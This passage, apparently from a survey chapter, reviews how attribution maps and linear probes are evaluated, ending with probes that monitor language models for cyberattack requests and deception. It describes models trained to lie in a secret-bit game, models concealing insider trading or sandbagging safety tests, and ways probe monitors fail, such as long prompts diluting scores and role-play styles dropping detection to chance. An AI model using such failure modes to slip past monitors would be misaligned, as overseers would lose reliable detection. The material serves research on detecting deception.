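A physical system with known equations can supply the right answer without a planted cue. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* compared seven attribution methods with the Lorenz-63 equations, using a separate reference for each family of methods. The ranges below exclude one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes back only positive contributions and matched its reference less well.

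| Measure | Against the family's own reference | Against another family's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores with the correct sign | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Correlation between the sizes of the scores | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

Anyone who marked integrated gradients against a plain derivative would therefore fail a method that had done its own job almost perfectly.

The explanations were least accurate where the network's forecasts were best. The state of the Lorenz system circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Inside a lobe, small errors barely grow, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong derivatives. Between the lobes, errors grow quickly, and the network's forecasts were worse but its derivatives were closer to the true ones. For six of the seven methods, the scores matched their reference better where the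 system stretches small disturbances much more in one direction than in another. The rank correlations between this unevenness and the error in the scores were −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast error rose slightly in the same places, with a correlation of 0.23.

The equations show what a perfect forecast depends on, but the network's forecast may depend on something else. Backpropagation calculates the network's derivatives exactly, so if the plain gradient differs from what the equations give, the difference comes from the network. With the other methods, a difference could come from the network, the method or both.

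### A probe that fits two labels

A planted answer can also show what a probe has learned to predict. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a single-author preprint from September, Jayabahu (2026) studied probes that read the truth from a language model's activations. Such a probe might detect deception, but it can score below chance on a model trained to deceive. That score does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

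In Jayabahu's experiment, the model plays a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that a probe can't identify the answer just from the letter the model is about to write. In the example below, K stands for 1 and L for 0.

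| | The user is an ally | The user is a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | K | L |

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, by rewarding it for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. After training, the model gave a false answer on every rival trial. He then fitted a linear probe on ally trials only, to predict the secret bit from the last layer's activation just before the answer. On about 150 held-out rival trials, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006, averaged over three training runs. A second probe, fitted on ally and rival trials together, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs.

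The bit was therefore still there. The first probe's low score should already have raised doubts that the information was lost, because a probe would score about 0.5 without it. An AUROC of 0.006 means the probe ranked the trials almost perfectly, but in reverse.

### Why the two readings sum to one

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe fitted to predict the bit is trained on the same activations and labels as one fitted to predict the prescribed answer, so it has the same weights. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". No test on ally trials can determine which of the two the probe predicts.

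On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one whose bit is 0. Counting ties as one half, the AUROC for the truth is

P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

For the prescribed answer, the positive cases are the trials whose bit is 0, so the AUROC is

P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₀ = s₁).

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one bit-1 trial and one bit-0 trial, in which the bit-1 trial scores higher. The prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so the AUROCs for the two add up to 1 if no scores are tied. For example, suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two trials whose true bit is 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two trials whose true bit is 0. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for the truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. In the same way,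 Gemma's "failed" truth probe, with an AUROC of 0.006, is an excellent probe for the prescribed answer, with an AUROC of 0.994.

This argument doesn't predict which label a probe will follow on rival trials. The table includes models that Jayabahu trained with rewards and one that he merely instructed to lie.

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, probe fitted on ally trials | AUROC, probe fitted on both |
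|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded with other training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half their answers were false. For these models, the probe fitted on ally trials did follow the truth.

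The second probe isn't just the first with its sign reversed, since a reversed probe would get the ally trials wrong. But Jayabahu did not keep the second kind of probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so we can't directly confirm that it works for both kinds of user. It also had about 700 training examples, half of them from rival trials. That is twice as many as the first probe had, and he did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The experiment therefore shows that a linear probe can still recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels.

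### Refitting the probe for every condition

The same ambiguity can make activations seem to change more than they do. Jayabahu prompted Llama-3.1-8B, without further training, with 15 differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals. When he fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each wording, the AUROC for the truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When he fitted one probe on a reference wording and applied it unchanged to the other 14, the AUROC ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

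For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. Differences in the model's behaviour don't explain the low score. The model lied to rivals 80.5% of the time under that wording and 80.3% under another, for which the refitted probe scored 0.998.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose an activation is (c·t, d·p), where t is the true bit and p is the prescribed answer, each 1 or −1, and c and d are how strongly the model represents each. On ally trials p = t, so the activation is t·(c, d), and a probe trained on these trials with a penalty on large weights gets weights proportional to (c, d). Let c = 2 and d = 1 with the reference wording, and c = 1 and d = 1.1 with the new wording. The probes then give these scores with the new wording.

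| Probe | Weights | Score on ally trials | Score on rival trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen from the reference wording | (2, 1) | 3.1t | 0.9t |
| Refitted to the new wording | (1, 1.1) | 2.21t | −0.21t |

Both probes are perfect on ally trials. On rival trials, the frozen probe has an AUROC of 1 and the refitted probe an AUROC of 0. The refitted probe would also score 1 if d were 0.9 instead of 1.1. So a small change in the relative strength of the two signals can reverse the result, even though the activations contain the true bit throughout.

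A frozen probe isn't always the better choice. When Jayabahu took probes from the original game and applied them to a version in which Gemma had to work out the bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. He recommends reporting the frozen and refitted scores side by side before attributing a difference to the activations.

### How much the secret-bit game can show

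The most important limit, which Jayabahu acknowledges, is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the second probe may be reading a copy of the prompt instead of anything the model worked out. He tested this with prompts that give the sizes of two queues and a rule for comparing them, such as "the bit is 1 if P is shorter than Q". In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was already readable at layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computed the bit before the probe could read it. But none of the models that had to infer the bit lied reliably to rivals, and three attempts to train one with rewards failed, so this version of the game doesn't reproduce the main result.

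It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the second probe detects. Adding that probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. In the instructed model, adding it changed the answers less than adding the ally-only probe's direction did, even though the second probe was better at detecting truth.

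The experiments cover one game with single-letter answers, and Jayabahu did not keep all the records needed for confidence intervals. He doesn't claim that aliasing caused the failures other researchers have reported. His remedy also requires examples in which the model is known to deceive, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. The argument about identical labels doesn't depend on any of this, and it applies beyond deception. Jayabahu cites a 2024 study by Lennart Bürger and others, who found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative sentences also reflects whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Adding negated sentences to the training data separated truth from negation.

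### From planted cues to real ones

Planting a cue in the data doesn't guarantee that the network learned to use it. Random labels largely resolve this problem for Zhou's networks, and counting how often the prediction switches does the same for those of Adebayo and colleagues. These checks establish that a network relies on the cue, but not which of the cue's pixels matter. If a network recognises a watermark by one letter, a faithful map can leave the rest of the watermark blank. Fully synthetic tests offer more control. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses such tests and compares them to a controlled laboratory for examining a method before it is deployed. It acknowledges that its settings may look primitive next to real data and the networks trained on them.

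Failures in simple cases probably carry over to real ones better than successes do. If a method misses a large watermark that is the network's only source of information, we have little reason to trust it to find a faint cue among many others. A success may depend on the cue being visible and confined to one place. Adebayo and colleagues mention a real network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which may leave traces all over an image. The blurred backgrounds in their tests resemble this case more than the tags do, and the attribution methods did badly on the blurred backgrounds.

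Physical models can be used to test larger networks, though the answers they provide are less certain. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a 2026 comparison by Tian and others between the derivatives of AI weather models and those of a conventional forecasting model. GraphCast's derivatives overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of ten. They were numerically exact, so the attribution method did not cause the error. But the conventional model only approximates the atmosphere, so a smaller disagreement would have been hard to interpret.

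Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen method before using it to interpret a real network. Developers would plant a known cue in their own data, train a network that has to use it, and check that the method finds it. This avoids much of the problem of test results not carrying over from one setting to another, because the test uses the images and type of network that the developers care about. But it can cover only the kinds of cue that they think to plant.

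## Studies with people

Researchers can also check attribution maps through studies with people, without planting a known signal. Some ask experts to mark the evidence in an image, then score the map by how well it matches those marks. Others give people a task, such as spotting a classifier's errors, and measure whether the map helps.

### Radiologists' outlines as the standard

In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and others tested how well seven attribution methods located ten common conditions on chest X-rays, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Two radiologists outlined each condition to set the standard, and three others drew their own outlines as a human benchmark. The maps fell short of that benchmark. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* concludes that the maps may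 not be ready for clinical use.

Studies of this kind usually report two measures, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses both. The first is the hit, which a map scores if its brightest point lies inside the expert's outline. The second is overlap, or intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map's bright region and the outline, divided by the total area they cover.

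Neither measure has an obvious chance level. The heart is in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a fixed box near the middle will usually overlap an enlarged heart. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026), a single-author preprint, therefore turns each map into a box and compares it with boxes of the same size in other positions. Qiu trained his own classifiers but used the outlines from the 2022 study, and counted a box as a success when at least a tenth of it lay inside the radiologists' box.

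| Method | Success rate | Best same-size box placed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping, the precursor of Grad-CAM | 65.3% | 60.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 59.8% | 60.6% |

On average, Grad-CAM's boxes did no better than boxes that ignored where the map was bright. Each method clearly beat the moved boxes for only two or three conditions. The three benchmark radiologists beat moved copies of their own boxes for four to seven of the seven or eight testable conditions, depending on how Qiu drew and compared the boxes. The radiologists had a slight advantage because this comparison included only conditions that both groups of readers had marked.

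Radiologists' outlines also differ from one another. In half of the cases, the benchmark outline was no more than 68% as large as the standard one, so their intersection over union could not exceed 0.68 even if the smaller outline lay entirely inside the larger. Radiologists also differ in where they look. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), one radiologist's gaze had a similarity of 0.632 with that of the others, compared with 0.437 for the best version of Grad-CAM. Correcting for the general tendency to look at the centre reduced the similarity between radiologists to 0.028.

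### What a match with an expert can show

A saliency map can be accurate even if it doesn't match an expert's outline. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that scoring maps against human annotations assumes that the network relies on the same features as people, and networks often don't. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) discusses the same problem for text, with the example of a review containing the words "used to be my favorite". People recognise this as a complaint, but a network might treat "favorite" as praise and still classify the review correctly because of some other sentence. An accurate map would then mark "favorite" as positive and score lower because it differs from the human annotation.

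A good match with radiologists' boxes doesn't show that a map is faithful to the classifier either. Qiu made one kind of map without using the classifier. A separate network, trained without diagnosis labels, scored each patch of an X-ray by how unusual it looked compared with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays. On a second collection of X-rays, these maps reached an intersection over union of at least 0.1 for 50.4% of the radiologists' boxes, averaged over eight conditions. Class activation mapping, which uses the classifier, reached 48.4%. The maps that contained no information about the classifier therefore did about as well as those that did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

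Qiu then multiplied the two kinds of map together, which raised the success rate to 59.8%. He also covered parts of the images and measured how much the classifier's output changed. By this test, the combined map was less faithful to the classifier than either class activation mapping or Grad-CAM, although it matched the radiologists best.

### Finding faulty networks

The early user studies tested whether people could do something useful with a map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, had 54 people act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for a network without faults and for two of the four faulty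 ones.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the network trained on wrong labels and a network whose last layer had random weights, but mainly because both named the wrong breeds. Most participants said that the map for the network that relied on the background did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended that network. When integrated gradients produced the maps, that network's median rating was the same as the faultless network's.

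The comparison condition was a network without faults, and every participant saw maps, so we can't tell from this study how much the maps helped. Adebayo's later study of planted cues included a group without explanations, whose median rating of faulty networks was only one point higher. The dog photographs may also have made the predicted labels unusually easy to check. People might rely more on maps when they know less about the subject.

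### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the network's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If half of the predictions were correct, these participants would be right 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

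Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust wrong predictions. The high acceptance rate fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because no group did this task without explanations. People may accept most of a classifier's predictions even without explanations.

In the main task, participants saw maps for four possible classes, without the class names, and had to choose the correct one. The comparison was again with chance (25%), because participants without maps could only have guessed. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM on the bird photographs, both for this task and for a variant in which participants had to choose the class that the network predicted.

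| Question | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Which class did the network predict? | 69.2% | 53.6% |

These figures suggest that the maps gave people some idea of which class the network favoured but didn't help them tell whether that class was correct. When the network was wrong, participants still picked out its prediction about half of the time, but they found the correct class no more often than they would have by guessing.

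Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a group without explanations. They asked 320 people to accept or reject a network's label for a photograph. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most groups also saw one type of visual aid. One aid was a heat map from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the network. Another showed the three training images from the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, judged by the network's activations.

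| Visual aid | Accuracy, everyday images | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation (pixels that best preserve the class score) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, similar examples helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM and the prominent-object map did. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either the examples or extremal perturbation than with no visual aid. Two thirds of the images in the pool had wrong labels, half of them because the researchers had altered the image to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group that judged dog breeds.

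The results changed when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often they occur in practice. For everyday images, a simple rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those with heat maps beat the rule by about 6 to 8 points. This includes the group with the prominent-object map, which contains no information about the classifier. A heat map can apparently help just by drawing attention to the object, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point about better decisions and faithfulness. For dog breeds, people did worse than the simple rule, with or without heat maps.

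### How accuracy can hide over-reliance

A saliency map can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching errors. In an invented example, a network is right 90% of the time, and users decide whether to accept each prediction.

| | Accept correct predictions | Accept wrong predictions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a map | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| With a map | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

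With the map, users are right more often because they accept more of the network's predictions, most of which are correct. But they catch only 20% of its errors, down from 60% without the map. If two thirds of the predictions were wrong, as in Nguyen's pool of images, the same behaviour would lower their accuracy from about 67% to 45%. To detect over-reliance, a study has to report separately how often users accept wrong predictions, with and without the map.

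People also seem willing to give up some accuracy for an explanation. Participants in *HIVE* said they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. But an explanation that makes wrong predictions more convincing could do the most damage in high-risk uses.

### Predicting what the network will do

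Colin and colleagues tested whether attribution maps help people understand a network well enough to predict its answers. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new images, and repeated this twice with other images. Some participants saw maps during the study phase, but nobody saw them during the test. Otherwise, a map could have given away the answer, for example by encoding the predicted class in one corner.

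The experiments had 1,150 participants, with about 30 in each group after screening. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps that mark eye-catching parts of the image and don't depend on the network, to control for the possibility that any heat map makes people pay more attention. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds for six of the eight groups.

| Map in the study phase | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
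|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching regions | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The first network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and Grad-CAM made this much easier to notice. In the leaf task, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all helped significantly. None of the methods helped with the foxes. Since the maps made without the network gave no comparable benefit in any task, the gains in the husky and leaf tasks probably came from information about the network.

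Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox maps failed because they show which regions of an image the network uses, but not which features of those regions matter. Even a perfectly faithful map could be useless for this task if it highlights the ears of both species, because it doesn't show whether the network responds to their size, shape or colour. In support of this explanation, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

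They also compared usefulness with scores on the deletion test and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. They take this as a warning about pursuing faithfulness too narrowly. But a deletion score depends on the fill value and the shape of the deleted region, so the result is stronger evidence about that test than about faithfulness itself. Both *HIVE* and Nguyen and colleagues found that overlap with human annotations also had little relationship with how people performed.

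### Recent studies with clinicians

Most of these participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar task, so clinicians might get more out of a map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but the maps' effect on decisions and over-reliance was less clear. Several studies linked explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts to better results on objective measures as well.

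One of the larger recent trials, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, compared AI predictions alone with predictions plus explanations. With explanations, the average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. This is better evidence about the effect of explanations than a comparison with unaided doctors, because the dermatologists had the predictions in both conditions. But the system was designed to give explanations like a dermatologist's, so ordinary heat maps may not produce the same gain.

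*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger effect for Grad-CAM itself. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they had the maps. They always read each scan first without the map and then with it, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look. A map that marks a suspected tumour also reveals the network's prediction, and the study did not test showing radiologists the prediction alone. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include this one.

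## Probes as monitors of language models

A popular language model receives too many requests for people to read them all, so companies use software to pick out the few exchanges that need a closer look. A second language model can read every exchange, but one as capable as the first may double the cost of the service. A probe costs far less because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

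### From token scores to an alarm

A language model computes an activation for each token (a word or part of a word), so a linear probe produces one score per token. A monitor has to combine these into a single score for the whole text, which is called pooling. It raises an alarm if the pooled score exceeds a threshold.

Pooling matters most for long texts. In an invented example, a probe scores each of the ten consecutive tokens that make up a harmful request at 5. It scores every other token at −1, except for one stray token in a harmless text, which also scores 5.

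| Text | Mean of all tokens | Highest token | Highest mean of ten tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a 20-token prompt | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful request in a 1,000-token prompt | −0.94 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless 1,000-token prompt | −0.99 | 5 | −0.4 |

The request barely changes the mean score of the long prompt. Using the highest token score detects the request, but doesn't distinguish it from the stray token. Long texts also contain more stray tokens. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token text raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token text 59% of the time. Averaging over short windows avoids both problems here, partly because the request is exactly as long as the window.

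To set the threshold, a developer can score a sample of ordinary traffic and pick a value that only a small share of the sample, such as 1%, exceeds. Ordinary traffic is then the baseline for every later score, and the 1% rate holds only as long as new traffic resembles the sample.

### Monitoring requests to Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate questions by people who defend computer systems. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on other kinds of text. Some test prompts were long and consisted mostly of computer code, with a harmful or harmless request added. The harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. Other tests used conversations that become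 malicious over several turns, and innocent questions about security, such as how a famous breach happened.

They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on innocent security questions 2. Attacks are rare, so even a low false alarm rate would affect many more users than there are attackers. They set the thresholds on one mix of prompts and measured the errors on another. For ordinary short prompts, for example, they used non-coding requests to set the threshold and coding requests to measure the errors.

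| Classifier | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest token | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
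| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reader | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

An attention probe replaces the plain mean over tokens with a weighted mean and learns the weights. It still missed most attacks in very long prompts. Using the highest token score instead caught all of them but raised an alarm on 44% of the harmless long prompts. The window version did well on both measures without training on long prompts. Including them made training 22 times as expensive. The weighted error can hide a serious failure. The linear probe's 6.18% looks tolerable, but the probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts.

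Kramár and colleagues also trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The median gain was only 0.3 points, whereas switching from the linear probe to the best architecture cut the error of a typical run from 6.4% to 2.5%.

Kramár and colleagues report an error of 2.50% for one of their probes, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they write that this probe outperforms all the language models they tested as readers. The main advantage of probes is therefore that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. When the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain 8% of prompts to Flash, the error is lower than for either alone, though the error bars are wide and the researchers compared the settings on the test data. Every classifier missed some of the attacks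 that the researchers had disguised. Google has since put probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is a true case, and a monitor detects 90% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless exchanges. In a million exchanges, it would detect about 90 of the 100 true cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

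| | True cases | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 90 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are correct. The monitor is still useful as a filter, because a flagged case is about 89 times as likely to be a true one as a case picked at random. But a single alarm does not justify suspending an account or accusing a model of lying. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

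A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the probe's. If it had the same error rates as the probe, it would keep 81 of the 90 correct alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice, a harmless question that resembles an attack may well trigger both.

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the true cases are, and it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. If 2% of harmless texts score above every true case and the rest score below every true case, the AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that allows only 1% false alarms misses every true case. A developer who can tolerate at most 1% false alarms needs to know the detection rate at that threshold.

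Very low false alarm rates are also hard to verify. If a monitor raises no alarm on n harmless texts, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3/n, so confirming a rate below 0.009% takes over 30,000 harmless texts. Ordinary traffic is not a reliable substitute at that rate, because if a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, the 90 that exceed the threshold may be mostly harmful. Someone has to read the highest-scoring exchanges before using them to set the threshold.

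### What counts as deception

An expert can label a request for a cyberattack by reading it, but a language model's false statement is harder to label because it may be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), also at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

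Behaviour can mislead people without being intended to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Testing for this intent requires changing what the owner or user seems to believe and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

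Many tests also ask the model to play a role. In an example from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. MASK labels the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

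A prompt can even change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. With the MASK prompts, a request to stop role-playing was almost always enough. Gemini may therefore have sincerely believed that it was Qwen, even though it gives its real name in other contexts.

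Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an explicit plan to deceive in that reasoning is a good basis for labelling the answer deceptive. But this method would label an answer honest if the model deceived without writing about it. A detector that scores well on such labels may only have learned to recognise text about deceiving.

### Instructions to deceive

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others proposed a simple way to train a deception probe, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests further. The researcher takes a factual statement, such as one about the size of blue whales, and presents it to the model as its own response. The preceding prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one version and a deceptive person in the other. The probe learns to identify which prompt was used from the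 model's activations. The researcher leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

The probe did well on very different material, such as conversations in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety test. Jayabahu reports that its AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The probe also flagged some completely honest responses. According to Natarajan and colleagues, probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.

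The training labels record which instruction the model received, not whether it deceived anyone. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, May 2026) separated the two by having Gemma 3 models answer 1,000 factual questions under an honest prompt and under one that asked for false answers. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the answers under the deceptive prompt were correct, so they may not have been lies. The table compares the probe's AUROC on the two kinds of answer.

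| Model size (parameters) | Told to lie and did | Told to lie but answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probe therefore doesn't detect whether the model carried out the deception. Kumar considers two explanations, that the probe detects an intention to deceive or that it merely recognises the kind of prompt, and thinks the scores favour the second. But the scores don't settle which is right, because a model that intended to lie but failed would probably get a high score too. Distinguishing the two would require testing the probe on lies that the model wasn't asked to tell.

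Kumar also asked the models to answer in a particular style, such as that of a pirate or a robot. On the largest model, this reduced the probe's average AUROC over eight styles to 0.485, which is about chance. A probe trained on four of the styles reached 0.983 on the other four, and Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse. But that probe also used a different layer from the first, and at that layer a probe trained without any styles already reached 0.921 on the same four. The more varied training data therefore added only 0.062, and most of the recovery seems to come from the change of layer.

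### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a better prompt pair could produce a universal deception probe. They wrote dozens of alternatives to the original pair, including one for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. They then tested the resulting probes on Gemma 2 9B with ten collections of honest and deceptive responses.

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
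|---|---|---|
| Original prompt pair | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best probe for each collection, chosen on that collection | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each probe using the same data they scored it on. When they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset and tested on the other half, the same probe came first on both in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each type of deception. On these, the probe made for that type beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the three best in only 8. Knowing the type of deception in advance evidently helps, but not reliably. The largest improvement, on part of MASK, raised the AUROC from 0.374 to only 0.697.

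Natarajan and colleagues compared 2,000 probes that differed in prompt pair, facts, layer and tokens to find which mattered most in training. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the facts only 2.5%. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of particular statements. But probes that detect only the kind of prompt would also depend heavily on their training prompts. These percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers.

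The information that a general probe misses is usually present in the activations. On nine of the ten collections, a probe trained on part of the collection reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) examines why probes fail to generalize. Its probe, trained on Llama-3.1-8B with examples of deceptive role-play, had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

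Yoo and Skapars then restricted the activations to the 100 directions in which the role-play examples vary most. Probes trained on the new tests within these directions reached AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950, so the role-play probe had failed because it relied on the wrong directions. Using labelled examples from the new tests, they found sets of about 8 to 15 directions on which a probe trained only on role-play did almost as well. Because a monitor for unknown kinds of deception would have no such examples, they also had a language model describe each direction and judge how well it would generalise. Keeping only the best-rated directions raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance.

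### Training on known falsehoods

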